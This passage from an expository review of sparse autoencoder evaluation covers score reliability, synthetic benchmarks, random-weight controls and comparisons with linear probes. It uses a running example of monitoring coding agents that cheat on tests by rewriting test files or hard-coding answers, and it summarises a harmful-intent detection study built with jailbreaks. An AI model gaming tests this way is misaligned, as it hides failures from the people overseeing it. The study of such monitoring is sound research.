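| Sparse probing, $k = 5$ | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Sparse probing, $k = 1$ | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Automated labelling | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| SCR, 10 features removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 features removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

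The last column shows how far apart two SAEs must be before a researcher who has run the test once on each can trust the difference. If a single score has standard deviation $s$, the difference between two has standard deviation $s\sqrt{2}$. Chanin estimated $s$ from only five runs, so the threshold uses the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which allows for the uncertainty in a small sample:

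$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

Two SAEs with the same true score would differ by more than this only 5 per cent of the time.

Suppose a researcher runs sae-probes with $k = 5$ on two SAEs, and SAE A scores 0.800 while SAE B scores 0.805. The gap of 0.005 is below the threshold of 0.008, so she has no good reason to prefer B. Two SAEs with the same true score would show a gap at least this large about 15 per cent of the time. If she ran the test five times on each SAE and compared the averages, the threshold would fall to about 0.003, and a gap that stayed at 0.005 would be reliable.

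For TPP with 50 features removed, the threshold is nearly as large as the score, so a competing SAE would have to score almost twice as high for a single run to show that it was better. These thresholds are rules of thumb, because the noise in a score varied by up to a factor of about two among the four SAEs that Chanin re-ran.

Chanin found sae-probes the most reliable measure overall. With one feature, its standard deviation was 0.001, compared with 0.009 for the original sparse probing, but with five features the advantage was small. Part of the explanation is that sae-probes averages over 113 datasets instead of 5. If errors on different datasets are independent and of similar size, this reduces the noise in the average by a factor of $\sqrt{113/5}$, or about 4.8. The average also depends less on the peculiarities of any one dataset. Unlike the original, sae-probes also tries several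 penalties on large probe weights and keeps the one that works best on held-out parts of the training data, so the result depends less on an arbitrary setting. Chanin credits both changes but did not test them separately.

Even a reliable difference between two SAEs may not come from their designs, because training the same design again produces a different SAE. Chanin trained four slight variants of the Matryoshka design three times each and computed 34 scores. Only seven scores differed between variants by clearly more than the noise from retraining and from repeated measurement during training. Four were basic measures from the reconstruction group, and the others were sae-probes with one feature, sae-probes with five features, and RAVEL's overall score. SCR was not among the seven, so someone who trains each variant once and picks the one with the highest SCR score is choosing largely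 by chance.

### Scores that fall during training

A measure of SAE quality should generally improve as an SAE trains. Chanin trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them repeatedly during training. Reconstruction, both kinds of sparse probing, automated labelling and RAVEL's overall score improved. TPP improved for all four SAEs when the test removed ten features or fewer, but fell for all four when it removed 50 or more. SCR fell for two of the four even at its usual setting of ten features. Taken at face value, the falling scores would mean that stopping training early produces a better SAE.

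### Comparing the scores with known features

A score can be steady and rise during training but still measure the wrong thing. To check for this, researchers need data with known features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generated artificial activations by adding up directions that they had chosen themselves:

$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{16{,}384} c_i\, d_i + b$$

Each $d_i$ is a true feature, a random direction in 768-dimensional space. Its strength $c_i$ is zero most of the time, and about 34 features are active at once. The features are designed to resemble those in a real model: some are much more common than others, some tend to occur together, and many form trees in which a specific feature ("golden retriever") can be active only if a general one ("dog") is. The researchers train an SAE on the activations without giving it the directions, then compare its dictionary with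 the true one.

Two scores compare the SAE's features with the true ones. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each SAE direction with a different true direction and averages the cosines between them, ignoring sign. A cosine of 1 means two directions are identical, and 0 means they are perpendicular. The F1 score measures whether an SAE feature is active at the right times, combining the share of its activations that are correct with the share of true cases in which it activates. The best SAE reached an F1 of about 0.88, while linear probes trained with labels averaged 0.974.

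Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, built artificial versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR, and calculated the rank correlation between each score and MCC. For features that the SAEs were large enough to learn, sparse probing with 16 features had correlations between 0.49 and 0.87, depending on the kind of task. When ten features were removed, TPP's correlation was −0.03, so it gave no information about MCC. SCR's correlation was 0.65 when ten features were removed, but −0.64 when 500 were removed, meaning that better SAEs then tended to score worse. Even with ten removed, 11 of the 35 SAEs scored higher on SCR than a perfect SAE that Chanin built from the true features. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP.

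Sparse probing accuracy on single features was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, even though their MCC values ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so it could not distinguish a fair SAE from a good one. Chanin could not check automated labelling or RAVEL against known features, because automated labelling needs real text and RAVEL needs a real model.

Another experiment showed which part of an SAE each score depends on. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a real SAE, so that every feature kept its activation strengths but received another feature's direction. The sparse probing score hardly changed (from 0.858 to 0.857), and the labelling score stayed at 0.790, because both tests use only the strengths the encoder computes. RAVEL's overall score fell from 0.697 to 0.290, because RAVEL uses the decoder to put an altered activation back into the model. A good label is therefore no evidence that adding or removing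 the feature's direction will change the behaviour the label describes.

### Why good reconstruction does not imply the right features

An SAE can reconstruct activations well from the wrong dictionary. Suppose two true features point in perpendicular directions and are always active together at equal strength. An SAE can replace both with one feature that points halfway between them. This reconstructs every activation perfectly with one active feature instead of two, so the wrong dictionary scores better on the training objective.

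Reconstruction scores can also mislead when the features are independent. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 true features, of which about 20 were active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active features. In the more realistic of their two versions, where some features were thousands of times more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance in the activations. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features for every activation, recovered 43 per cent.

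Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. In the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 9 per cent of features account for nearly 60 per cent of all activity. An SAE can therefore learn those features, approximate the rest and still explain most of the variance. If real models behave similarly, features for rare events, such as a coding agent cheating, are among the most likely to be missing from the SAE.

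Even when all 3,200 features were equally common, three of the designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, which fixes the number of active features only on average across a batch, closely matched just three features. TopK recovered 99.9 per cent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that matching pursuit, an SAE design that picks its features one after another, reconstructed their activations best but recovered features poorly. When they made the true directions overlap more, its reconstruction improved and its recovery got worse.

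The ranking of designs is less certain than the gap between reconstruction and recovery. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best of the five designs they tried. Korznikov and colleagues tested four designs on SynthSAEBench, using their own settings and a different measure of recovery, and found that Matryoshka SAEs came last.

### SAEs with random parts

Real models have no list of true features to check SAEs against, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions trained with one part kept at or near its random starting values. If a score reflects what an SAE has learned about the model's features, the ordinary SAE should score much better.

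They built three such versions. One has a frozen decoder, so its dictionary consists of random directions, and only the encoder learns when to use them. Another has a soft-frozen decoder, whose directions can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting positions. The third has a frozen encoder, so random weights determine which inputs a feature responds to, and training adjusts only the activation threshold and the decoder. The results below are for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 160 active features.

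| Score | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Sparse probing, five features | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| RAVEL | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues summarise the frozen and trained SAEs as nearly tied. The frozen version scores 0.87 against the trained SAE's 0.90 on automated labelling, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on the RAVEL test, which they call causal editing. But these figures use the best frozen version for each score, and no single version comes close to the trained SAE on all three. The frozen decoder nearly matches it on sparse probing but is far behind on RAVEL.

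An SAE with a random dictionary can score 0.69 on sparse probing, so a score of 0.72 is not by itself evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a given concept by chance. Automated labelling has a similar weakness. When Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on the language model Pythia-1B and on an untrained version of the same network, the trained model's SAEs had only slightly better labelling scores, though they did much better on sparse probing.

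Training an SAE still improved its scores in most of the comparisons made by Korznikov and colleagues. For each score, they compared a trained SAE with a frozen version 30 times, across three layers of two models. The trained SAE was significantly better in 21 comparisons on sparse probing, 20 on RAVEL and all 30 on variance explained.

The frozen versions also learn a good deal. Freezing the decoder still lets the encoder train, and Chanin's shuffling experiment showed that sparse probing and automated labelling depend only on the encoder. Freezing the encoder is therefore the harder test for these two scores, and it lowers them more. Sparse probing with one feature drops from 0.72 to 0.64, and only about 30 per cent of features get a labelling score above 0.7.

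The soft-frozen decoder is less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that its directions have practically no chance of coming within a cosine of 0.8 of any particular true feature. But a direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point $u$ can be written as

$$v = 0.8\,u + 0.6\,w,$$

where training can choose $w$ freely among the directions perpendicular to $u$. It can therefore reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any target, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A stricter limit of 0.95 still allows a cosine of about 0.3. Under that limit, RAVEL fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and sparse probing from 0.66 to 0.64.

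Chanin tested an SAE whose encoder and decoder were both random, with only the threshold adjusted to give the usual number of active features. It did much worse than the trained SAE, scoring 0.744 against 0.858 on sparse probing, 0.694 against 0.790 on automated labelling, and 0.291 against 0.697 on RAVEL. The random SAE's labelling score is about what a judge would get by always answering "no". These measures can distinguish a trained SAE from a fully random one, but do so less reliably when the SAE is only partly random.

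One defence of SAEs is that they may represent concepts through groups of features rather than single ones. Korznikov and colleagues reply that researchers mostly label and edit features one at a time, so features that were meaningful only in groups would undermine the main uses of SAEs. They also report that when sparse probing used five features, the best frozen version still scored within 3 to 8 per cent of the trained SAE.

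Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who develop SAEs themselves, point out that SAEs fall short even on artificial data in which every feature is a direction. They therefore reject, as a full explanation, another common defence, that SAEs fail because real models may not store every concept as a single direction, and conclude that SAE designs and training methods need to improve. According to the documentation for Decode Research's *SynthSAEBench*, the benchmark complements tests on real models, and a design that fails even under its controlled conditions is unlikely to work on real models. Korznikov and colleagues likewise describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs.

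### What a good local score supports

A good local score supports a claim about the task that produced it. If one SAE feature identifies French documents with 95 per cent accuracy on held-out text, a user can rely on it to sort similar documents. The claim that the SAE has found the model's own features needs stronger evidence, and Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen versions on the same data, scoring them on the same tests, and repeating the comparison with several random seeds. A poor score is also useful because it lets a researcher discard an SAE before paying for hundreds of agent runs.

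An average score over many features or concepts is weak evidence about any single feature. Karvonen and colleagues describe absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. A feature for words that begin with S may be active on 95 per cent of such words but inactive on an arbitrary 5 per cent, because other features cover those words. Similarly, a feature labelled "cheating on tests" could respond to rewritten test files but miss hard-coded answers, even in an SAE with excellent average scores.

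She should therefore score that feature directly on code and logs from runs known to be honest or dishonest, including several kinds of cheating. If the feature separates the honest runs from the dishonest ones, she has good reason to include it in her forecast for the 500 repair tasks. She does not yet know how accurate that forecast will be, or whether a simpler method would do as well.

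## Comparing with simple methods on labelled data

An SAE feature that separates honest runs from dishonest ones is worth using only if simpler methods do worse. The researcher can begin to check this before running any agents by comparing the methods on labelled texts. This comparison cannot show that the feature will forecast cheating, but if an ordinary probe recognises cheating in text better than the SAE does, she needs a specific reason to expect the SAE to do better on agent runs.

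### Choosing the methods to beat

A baseline is a simple method used for comparison, and different baselines test different explanations of a readout's success. A linear probe on the raw activations tests whether the SAE contributes anything. An SAE probe is a linear probe on selected SAE features, as in SAEBench's sparse probing. Feature strengths are computed from the activation alone, so the SAE probe uses no information that the raw activation lacks. When all the selected features are active, ReLU leaves their values unchanged, and the SAE probe is equivalent to a linear probe on the raw activation with weights $\sum_i w_i e_i$, where $w_i$ is the SAE probe's weight on feature $i$ and $e_i$ holds the encoder's weights for that feature.

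An SAE probe might overfit less than a raw probe, whose thousands of free weights can fit chance patterns in a small sample. The SAE probe can use only a few directions that the SAE found in unlabelled text. This restriction helps if some of those directions match the concept.

Researchers can use a text classifier to test whether they need the activations. The simplest kind is a bag-of-words classifier, which counts the words in a text and ignores their order. Keyword search is less work because it needs no training. For example, a researcher could search an agent's log for commands that edit test files. She could also ask a language model whether the log shows cheating. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes a mix of prompting and probing, in which a prompt explains the monitoring task to the model and a linear probe then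 reads the resulting activations.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with several simple baselines on two tasks. In detection, a method must tell whether a text contains a given concept. In steering, it must make the model bring the concept into its answers, which a language model grades from 0 to 2.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.940 | – |
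| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Bag of words | 0.914 | – |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| SAE feature chosen by its automatic label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Choosing features by their automatic labels gave much worse detection than counting words. When Wu and colleagues instead chose the feature that best separated labelled examples, the same SAEs did about as well as word counts. The low score of 0.695 therefore came mainly from poor labels, a weakness they acknowledge. The bag-of-words result also shows that vocabulary was enough for most of the detection task, so a score of 0.917 is not evidence that reading activations is worthwhile.

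### Adding SAE probes to a set of methods

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for conditions in which SAE probes would have an advantage. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, which later became the sae-probes benchmark. The tasks range from easy ones, such as recognising Python code, to hard ones, such as judging whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another.

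For each text, they took the last token's activation from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They trained five kinds of classifier on the raw activations, each with ten possible settings: logistic regression, logistic regression on the main directions of variation, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. For the SAE probes, they used SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and a million features, and chose 16 or 128 features by the same rule as SAEBench.

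They then asked whether someone who already has the five baselines would gain by adding SAE probes, a test they call the "quiver of arrows". The user trains every available method, picks the one with the highest AUROC on validation data (labelled examples kept out of training), and applies it to the test data. If $B$ is the set of baselines, $S$ the set of SAE probes and $m(X)$ the method that the user would pick from a set $X$, the gain is

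$$\Delta = \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{test}}\big(m(B \cup S)\big) - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{test}}\big(m(B)\big).$$

Suppose the best baseline scores 0.90 on the validation data and 0.89 on the test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. The user picks the SAE probe, and $\Delta$ is −0.02.

A head-to-head comparison can undervalue a specialised method. Suppose an SAE probe beats the best baseline by 0.05 on 10 of the 113 tasks and loses by 0.05 on the rest. It loses by an average of 0.041. But if the user can identify those ten tasks from the validation data, adding the probe to the set of available methods raises performance by 0.05 on those tasks and by 0.004 on average across all 113. A head-to-head comparison can also overrate SAEs. A researcher who tries many SAE probes and reports whichever does best on the test data will sometimes report one that did well by chance. In the quiver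 test, the researcher chooses the method before seeing the test scores.

With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, SAE probes had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks. Adding them to the methods to choose from slightly lowered average test performance. This could not have happened if validation scores always identified the better method, so some of the SAE probes' validation wins were luck.

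Kantamneni and colleagues had expected little from SAEs with plentiful data, so they also tried four harder conditions:

- **Few examples:** they trained on between 2 and 1,024 examples.
- **Class imbalance:** positive examples made up between 5 and 95 per cent of the data.
- **Label noise:** they flipped up to half of the training labels at random.
- **Distribution shift:** on eight tasks, they changed the test texts, for example by translating them or by replacing historical figures with cartoon characters.

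The quiver test depends on validation data that resemble the test data, so the researchers used it only for scarce examples and class imbalance. For label noise and distribution shift, they compared one SAE probe with logistic regression. SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement at any number of examples, class balance or noise level, and they generalised worse than logistic regression under distribution shift. In some settings, SAE probes won on validation score for as many as 40 tasks, partly because many methods tied when examples were scarce and the ties went to the SAE. The results for scarce examples, imbalance and noise also held on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with a different family of SAEs.

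One SAE feature failed under distribution shift because it was specific to English. It recognised the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC on French translations was 0.64. Kantamneni and colleagues had the phrase translated into 15 languages and found that the feature was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. Its automatic label mentioned living rooms but not the restriction to English. A feature for cheating could be just as narrow, for example by responding to rewritten tests in Python but not in Java.

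The comparison used layer 20, which was the best layer for the baselines, and SAE probes might have done better at another layer. Adding several SAE probes at once also makes the user more likely to be misled by chance. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore compared the best SAE probe directly with the best baseline, and the SAE probe still did worse. They add that even a perfect dictionary of the model's features might help a probe only slightly, so the results do not establish how good the SAEs' dictionaries are.

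### When the baseline is too weak

An earlier study at Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAE probes. It represented each text by the maximum of each SAE feature over all tokens, and built the raw-activation baseline the same way. But a single number in a raw activation rarely has a meaning of its own, so its maximum over a text is not very informative, and this made the baseline weak.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested this explanation on 60 of their tasks. SAE probes that read only the last token beat the baseline on 2.2 per cent of tasks. When the SAE probes could use the maximum over all tokens while the baseline still read only the last one, they won 19.6 per cent. The researchers then gave the baseline a better way to use the whole text:

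$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(h_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{h_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{h_s \cdot q}}$$

Here $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$, the learned vector $q$ determines how much weight each token gets, and $v$ determines what the probe detects at each token. When this probe was available and validation data determined whether each side used the last token or the whole text, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7 per cent. Most of the SAEs' apparent advantage had come from using more of the text.

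SAE features also helped to find errors in the datasets. In a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, one feature for ungrammatical text repeatedly contradicted the labels, and often the labels were wrong. A majority vote of three language models differed from a quarter of the labels. The researchers also found the problem with ordinary logistic regression, by reading the sentences where it contradicted the labels with the most confidence. On the mislabelled sentences, however, the single SAE feature was considerably more accurate than a probe trained on the faulty labels. This is one of the few results in the study where the SAE kept a clear advantage.

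### Detecting harmful intent

In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a test of SAE probes under distribution shift. The probes had to recognise requests for harmful help. The team expected SAE probes to do better than linear probes on the shifted data, but not on familiar data.

The training data combined harmful requests from one public collection with harmless instructions from another. The team made the task harder by adding jailbreaks (text meant to get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse) to some harmful requests. They also created requests that looked harmful but weren't, for instance by asking only how many words a harmful request contained. A harmful request kept the label "harmful" even if the jailbreak worked, so the label described the user's intent and not the model's behaviour.

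The dataset had 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 examples for testing under distribution shift. The shifted examples came from other collections and used jailbreaks and harmless transformations absent from training. The probes used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

The linear probe on raw activations was close to perfect on both familiar and shifted data. The best single SAE feature did worse on both. Probes with five or more SAE features were nearly perfect on familiar data but lost accuracy on the shifted data, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

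Smith and colleagues checked whether they had used the wrong SAEs. The original SAEs' training data did not include the model's own chat responses, so the team trained them further on chat data. This improved the SAE probes, and the best single feature came close to the linear probe in some cases, but a gap remained. Adding the task's own prompts to the SAE's training data made no significant difference. Part of the gap came from information that the SAE lost, since a probe on the SAE's reconstruction did slightly worse than one on the original activation.

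The comparison was somewhat unfair to the SAEs, because the linear probe benefited from data that the SAE had helped to clean. While inspecting the SAE features that best separated the two classes, the team found one that responded to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so the team removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. Without this step, the probe might have learned to rely on question marks and failed on the shifted set. The team thinks simpler methods would probably have found the problem too, given more time.

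### What a strong baseline shows

In the discussion under the post, Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disputed what the experiment had tested. He thought it tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small number of sensible concepts. That hypothesis is interesting, but it could be false however good the SAE is. Even an SAE that split activations perfectly into meaningful features might not produce probes that generalise much better than ordinary ones.

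A member of the DeepMind team replied that the size of the gap still mattered. SAEs that did nearly as well as linear probes would have been acceptable, but a clear gap suggested that the SAEs had failed to find the right concept, or that the model had no single concept of harmful intent. The experiment was also only one reason the team changed direction. Other practical tests had gone badly, SAEs had several known faults, and the few successes seemed contrived or concerned discovery.

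Marks distinguished two conclusions that people can draw from a strong baseline. The first is that the task was easier than it looked, so an SAE's success on it was weaker evidence for SAEs than people had thought. The second is that interpretability beats simpler methods on fewer tasks than people had thought, which counts against interpretability in general. How much weight each conclusion deserves depends on the baseline. In an exercise where teams looked for a model's hidden objective, searching the training data by meaning worked well. That baseline doesn't use the model's internals, so Marks took its success mainly as evidence that interpretability was less necessary for the exercise. When linear probes find the same dataset errors as SAEs, however, much of the credit shifts from SAEs to probes, which also use the model's internals.

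However, he would usually count a linear probe as a non-interpretability baseline if its user wants only the classification and never examines the direction. On that view, the harmful-intent result supports monitoring with activations but doesn't count as an interpretability success. This distinction matters to someone deciding which research to fund, though a company that wants to catch cheating runs may not care about it.

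Marks thinks a fairer test would let people use their understanding of SAE features to choose which ones a probe may use. Kantamneni and colleagues had already tried a small version of this, with a language model in place of a person. On three tasks where SAE probes performed poorly under distribution shift, the language model ranked eight features by how relevant their labels sounded, and the researchers dropped the lowest-ranked ones. This helped on two of the three tasks, but going from eight features to one raised AUROC by only 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the shift had lowered it. In the "living room" task, the lowest-ranked feature, labelled as representing laboratory equipment, did slightly better on French text than the one for living rooms (0.648 against 0.640). The labels were therefore a poor guide to which features would generalise.

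Another commenter objected that the model's concept of harm may differ slightly from the benchmark's, a problem that applies to every comparison on human labels. An SAE feature that captured the model's concept exactly would then score worse than a probe trained on the benchmark's labels, yet might better predict what the model does. The commenter suggested predicting, partway through a request, whether the model will refuse. Neither study did this, so their results are strong evidence about recognising properties of text but weaker evidence about forecasting behaviour.

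### Predicting the errors of image classifiers

In *FailSAE*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) did use the model's behaviour as the outcome, and SAEs outperformed the other methods. They predicted whether CLIP, which classifies an image by finding the text description that fits it best, would misclassify each image. The errors occurred on ordinary images, images with added noise or blur, and images altered by an attacker.

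The SAE has 49,152 features and takes its input from the second-to-last layer of CLIP's image network. The method averages each feature's strength over all parts of the image, keeps the 300 strongest features and passes them to a five-layer neural network that predicts failure. Training has three stages. First, the SAE learns to reconstruct activations in the usual way. Then the predictor learns from labelled failures while the SAE stays fixed. Finally, both train together on the sum of their two losses, so the labels also change the SAE's features.

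The table gives the AUROC for telling errors from correct classifications on three image collections. SuperMentor, the strongest competing method, is a neural network that takes the images as input rather than CLIP's activations.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 0.776 | 0.682 | 0.646 |
| SAE without the joint stage | 0.821 | 0.734 | 0.702 |
| SAE without the predictor-only stage | 0.908 | 0.802 | 0.774 |
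| SAE with all three stages | 0.939 | 0.856 | 0.814 |
| SuperMentor | 0.917 | 0.806 | 0.776 |

Removing the SAE gave the worst result on every collection. But an SAE that had never been trained on failures improved on raw activations by only about 0.05 and did much worse than SuperMentor. Adding the joint stage produced about 70 per cent of the full method's gain over raw activations.

More labelled data cannot explain all of this. The predictor-only stage and the joint stage each used a different 5 per cent of the labelled images, so the two versions that skip one of these stages were trained on the same number of labelled images. The version with joint training was still ahead by 0.07 to 0.09.

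Training the encoder on the failure labels also makes the SAE the first layer of a supervised neural network. The natural control would add a layer of 49,152 units to the raw-activation predictor and train it on the same failures, without the sparsity penalty or the reconstruction loss. Ma and colleagues do not report this control, so the gain may come from a large trainable layer rather than from sparse features. Keeping only 300 features also made little difference. Using all 49,152 lowered the accuracy of the four-way prediction (correct, or one of the three kinds of error) by 0.4 to 2.3 percentage points.

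The smaller gain from the untuned SAE is harder to reconcile with the results on text. It may come from averaging over the image, because an SAE feature that is active in one corner still has a positive average, whereas positive and negative values in raw activations can cancel out. If so, a raw-activation baseline that learned which parts of the image to weight most might close the gap. A similar baseline closed much of the SAE advantage on whole texts. Ma and colleagues also built their test set in much the same way as their training set, so the experiment did not test new kinds of failure. On ImageNet-1K, the full method still had a false-positive rate of 65 per cent when its true-positive rate was 95 per cent.

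### Steering with better-chosen features

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the *AxBench* comparison was unfair to SAEs. They replaced its automatic labels with tags that users had attached to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" on the sports forum. If a feature is active on more than a certain share of a post's tokens, the method predicts that the post has the tag. It scores each pairing of a feature and a tag by

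$$F = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + c\,FP + FN}, \qquad c = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)},$$

where $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ count correct detections, false alarms and misses, and $\pi$ is the share of posts with the tag. They set $\pi_0$ to 0.001. For a tag on 5 per cent of posts, $c$ is then about 53, so one false alarm costs as much as 53 misses. The score therefore favours features that are active almost exclusively on one topic.

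They dropped rare tags and features that seemed to have little influence on the model's output, then kept the 50 best pairs. They steered by fixing a feature's strength at a chosen value on every token, and tuned that value separately for each feature, while *AxBench* had used one setting for all. The grade is the harmonic mean of three scores, each 0, 1 or 2, for fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give a grade of 1.5, and any zero makes the grade zero.

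On several forums, SAE steering scored far above the 0.165 that Wu and colleagues had reported for SAEs and came close to the LoRA score in *AxBench*, but prompting remained better. Features chosen by the new method steered better than random ones when both kept their old automatic labels, so the choice of feature accounts for part of the improvement. Leaving out the filter for influence on the output made only a modest difference, as did using SAEs with more active features.

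The comparison with LoRA is uneven because Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from *AxBench*, which used different concepts. Prompting scored higher on the Stack Exchange tags than on the old labels, which suggests that the tags are easier to steer towards and that LoRA might have scored higher on them too. Their method also keeps the concepts for which the SAE has a good feature, whereas a user normally starts with a concept, and the SAE may not have a good feature for it. The results show that some SAE features are effective controls, but not that an SAE will have such a feature for cheating, or that the feature's strength would forecast cheating if it did.

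### How the use of labels explains the disagreement

Whether features were chosen with labelled examples explains much of the variation among the SAE results, but not why SAEs do worse than linear probes. In *AxBench*, choosing features this way raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. Jørgensen and Hansen got better steering with a stricter score, separate tuning for each feature and freedom to choose the concepts. Kantamneni et al. and Smith et al. also chose features with labels, and their SAE probes still did worse than probes on raw activations.

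Unlike those two studies, *FailSAE* used labels to train the SAE itself. The DeepMind team had added its task's prompts to the SAE's training data without the labels and saw no clear benefit. Relevant data alone may therefore not be enough, since learning a rare or subtle property does little to reduce reconstruction error. Training on the labels encourages the SAE to learn the property, but the SAE then loses the advantage of needing no labels.

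For the cheating study, the researcher could tune an SAE on a few hundred labelled runs. She should then train a linear probe and an ordinary neural network of similar size on the same runs, give all three the whole log as input, and choose between them using validation runs from projects not used to train or tune any of them.

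## Testing whether a tool helps predict a model's decisions

The researcher needs to measure uplift, which is the gain in prediction from adding a readout to a predictor that already has all the information available without looking inside the model. Even if the tuned SAE recognises cheating in held-out runs better than the linear probe and the neural network do, a company that already uses a language model to read its agents' logs may gain nothing from the SAE, because the logs may show everything it detects.

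### The uplift design

A single predictor forecasts each case twice, once from the transcript (the record of the model's inputs and outputs) and once from the transcript and the readout. Everything else stays the same. If $S$ is the predictor's score on behaviour it has not seen, $T$ the transcript and $R$ the readout, the uplift is

$$U = S(T, R) - S(T).$$

In the cheating study, a language model could read each of the 500 logs up to the agent's first edit and estimate the probability that the agent will cheat. It would then repeat the estimate with a list of active SAE features attached to each log. If its AUROC rose from 0.78 to 0.79, the uplift would be 0.01, even if predicting from the SAE features alone gave an AUROC of 0.75.

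The design comes from research on simulatability, which is how well an observer can predict a model's outputs. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) identified two ways an observer can predict correctly with a worthless explanation. The observer may guess the output from the input alone, or the explanation may restate the output. Comparing the observer with one who has no explanation controls for the first problem but not the second.

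In *ALMANACS*, Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 predict how two small language models would answer yes-or-no questions on 12 safety-related topics. For each new question, GPT-4 saw the ten most similar earlier questions with the model's answers, and in some conditions an explanation of each answer. It never saw an explanation of the answer it had to predict, since that could have given the answer away. The questions also had no objectively correct answers, so an explanation couldn't help GPT-4 just by teaching it the subject. An explanation that taught it calculus, for example, would help it predict a competent model's answers to calculus questions without containing anything about that model.

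None of the explanation methods, which included attention weights and the models' own stated reasoning, beat the control without explanations when averaged over all topics. Mills and colleagues also gave GPT-4 explanations they knew to be true, and its predictions improved. Without this check, the first result could have meant that GPT-4 was unable to use explanations.

A language model is an inexpensive predictor, but it may solve the task itself and make little use of the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict text classifiers' labels. The researchers chose test cases so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. Predictors given only the task and the class names scored above 0.7 on several datasets, so they must have matched at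 least 40 per cent of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations changed few of their predictions.

Researchers can make the prediction task harder by replacing the class names with neutral labels such as "Class_1", but the best explanation then only revealed which name belonged to which label. Poché and colleagues recommend deliberately including this kind of explanation as a baseline, testing more cases where the model makes mistakes, and using several predictors. Their predictors had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so larger ones may make better use of explanations.

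### The elicitation confounder and a limit on uplift

A baseline can also be too weak because it doesn't include questioning the model. If prompting a coding agent would reveal that it hard-coded answers, an SAE feature that reveals the same thing will look useful next to a predictor given only the log. This is the elicitation confounder, the error of crediting an internal method with information that prompting would also have revealed.

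*Pando* gives an upper limit on what a readout can add once someone has asked. Let $D$ be a set of inputs with the model's answers, $V$ the model's own explanation, $W$ the readout, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's yes-or-no decision on it. If $\mathrm{Acc}^*$ is the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the information in brackets, which also sees $X$, then

$$0 \le \mathrm{Acc}^*(D,V,W) - \mathrm{Acc}^*(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}.$$

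The term $I$ is conditional mutual information. It measures how much the readout reduces uncertainty about the decision, on average, for someone who already knows $D$, $V$ and $X$. It is measured here in nats, and a fair coin toss has about 0.693 nats of uncertainty.

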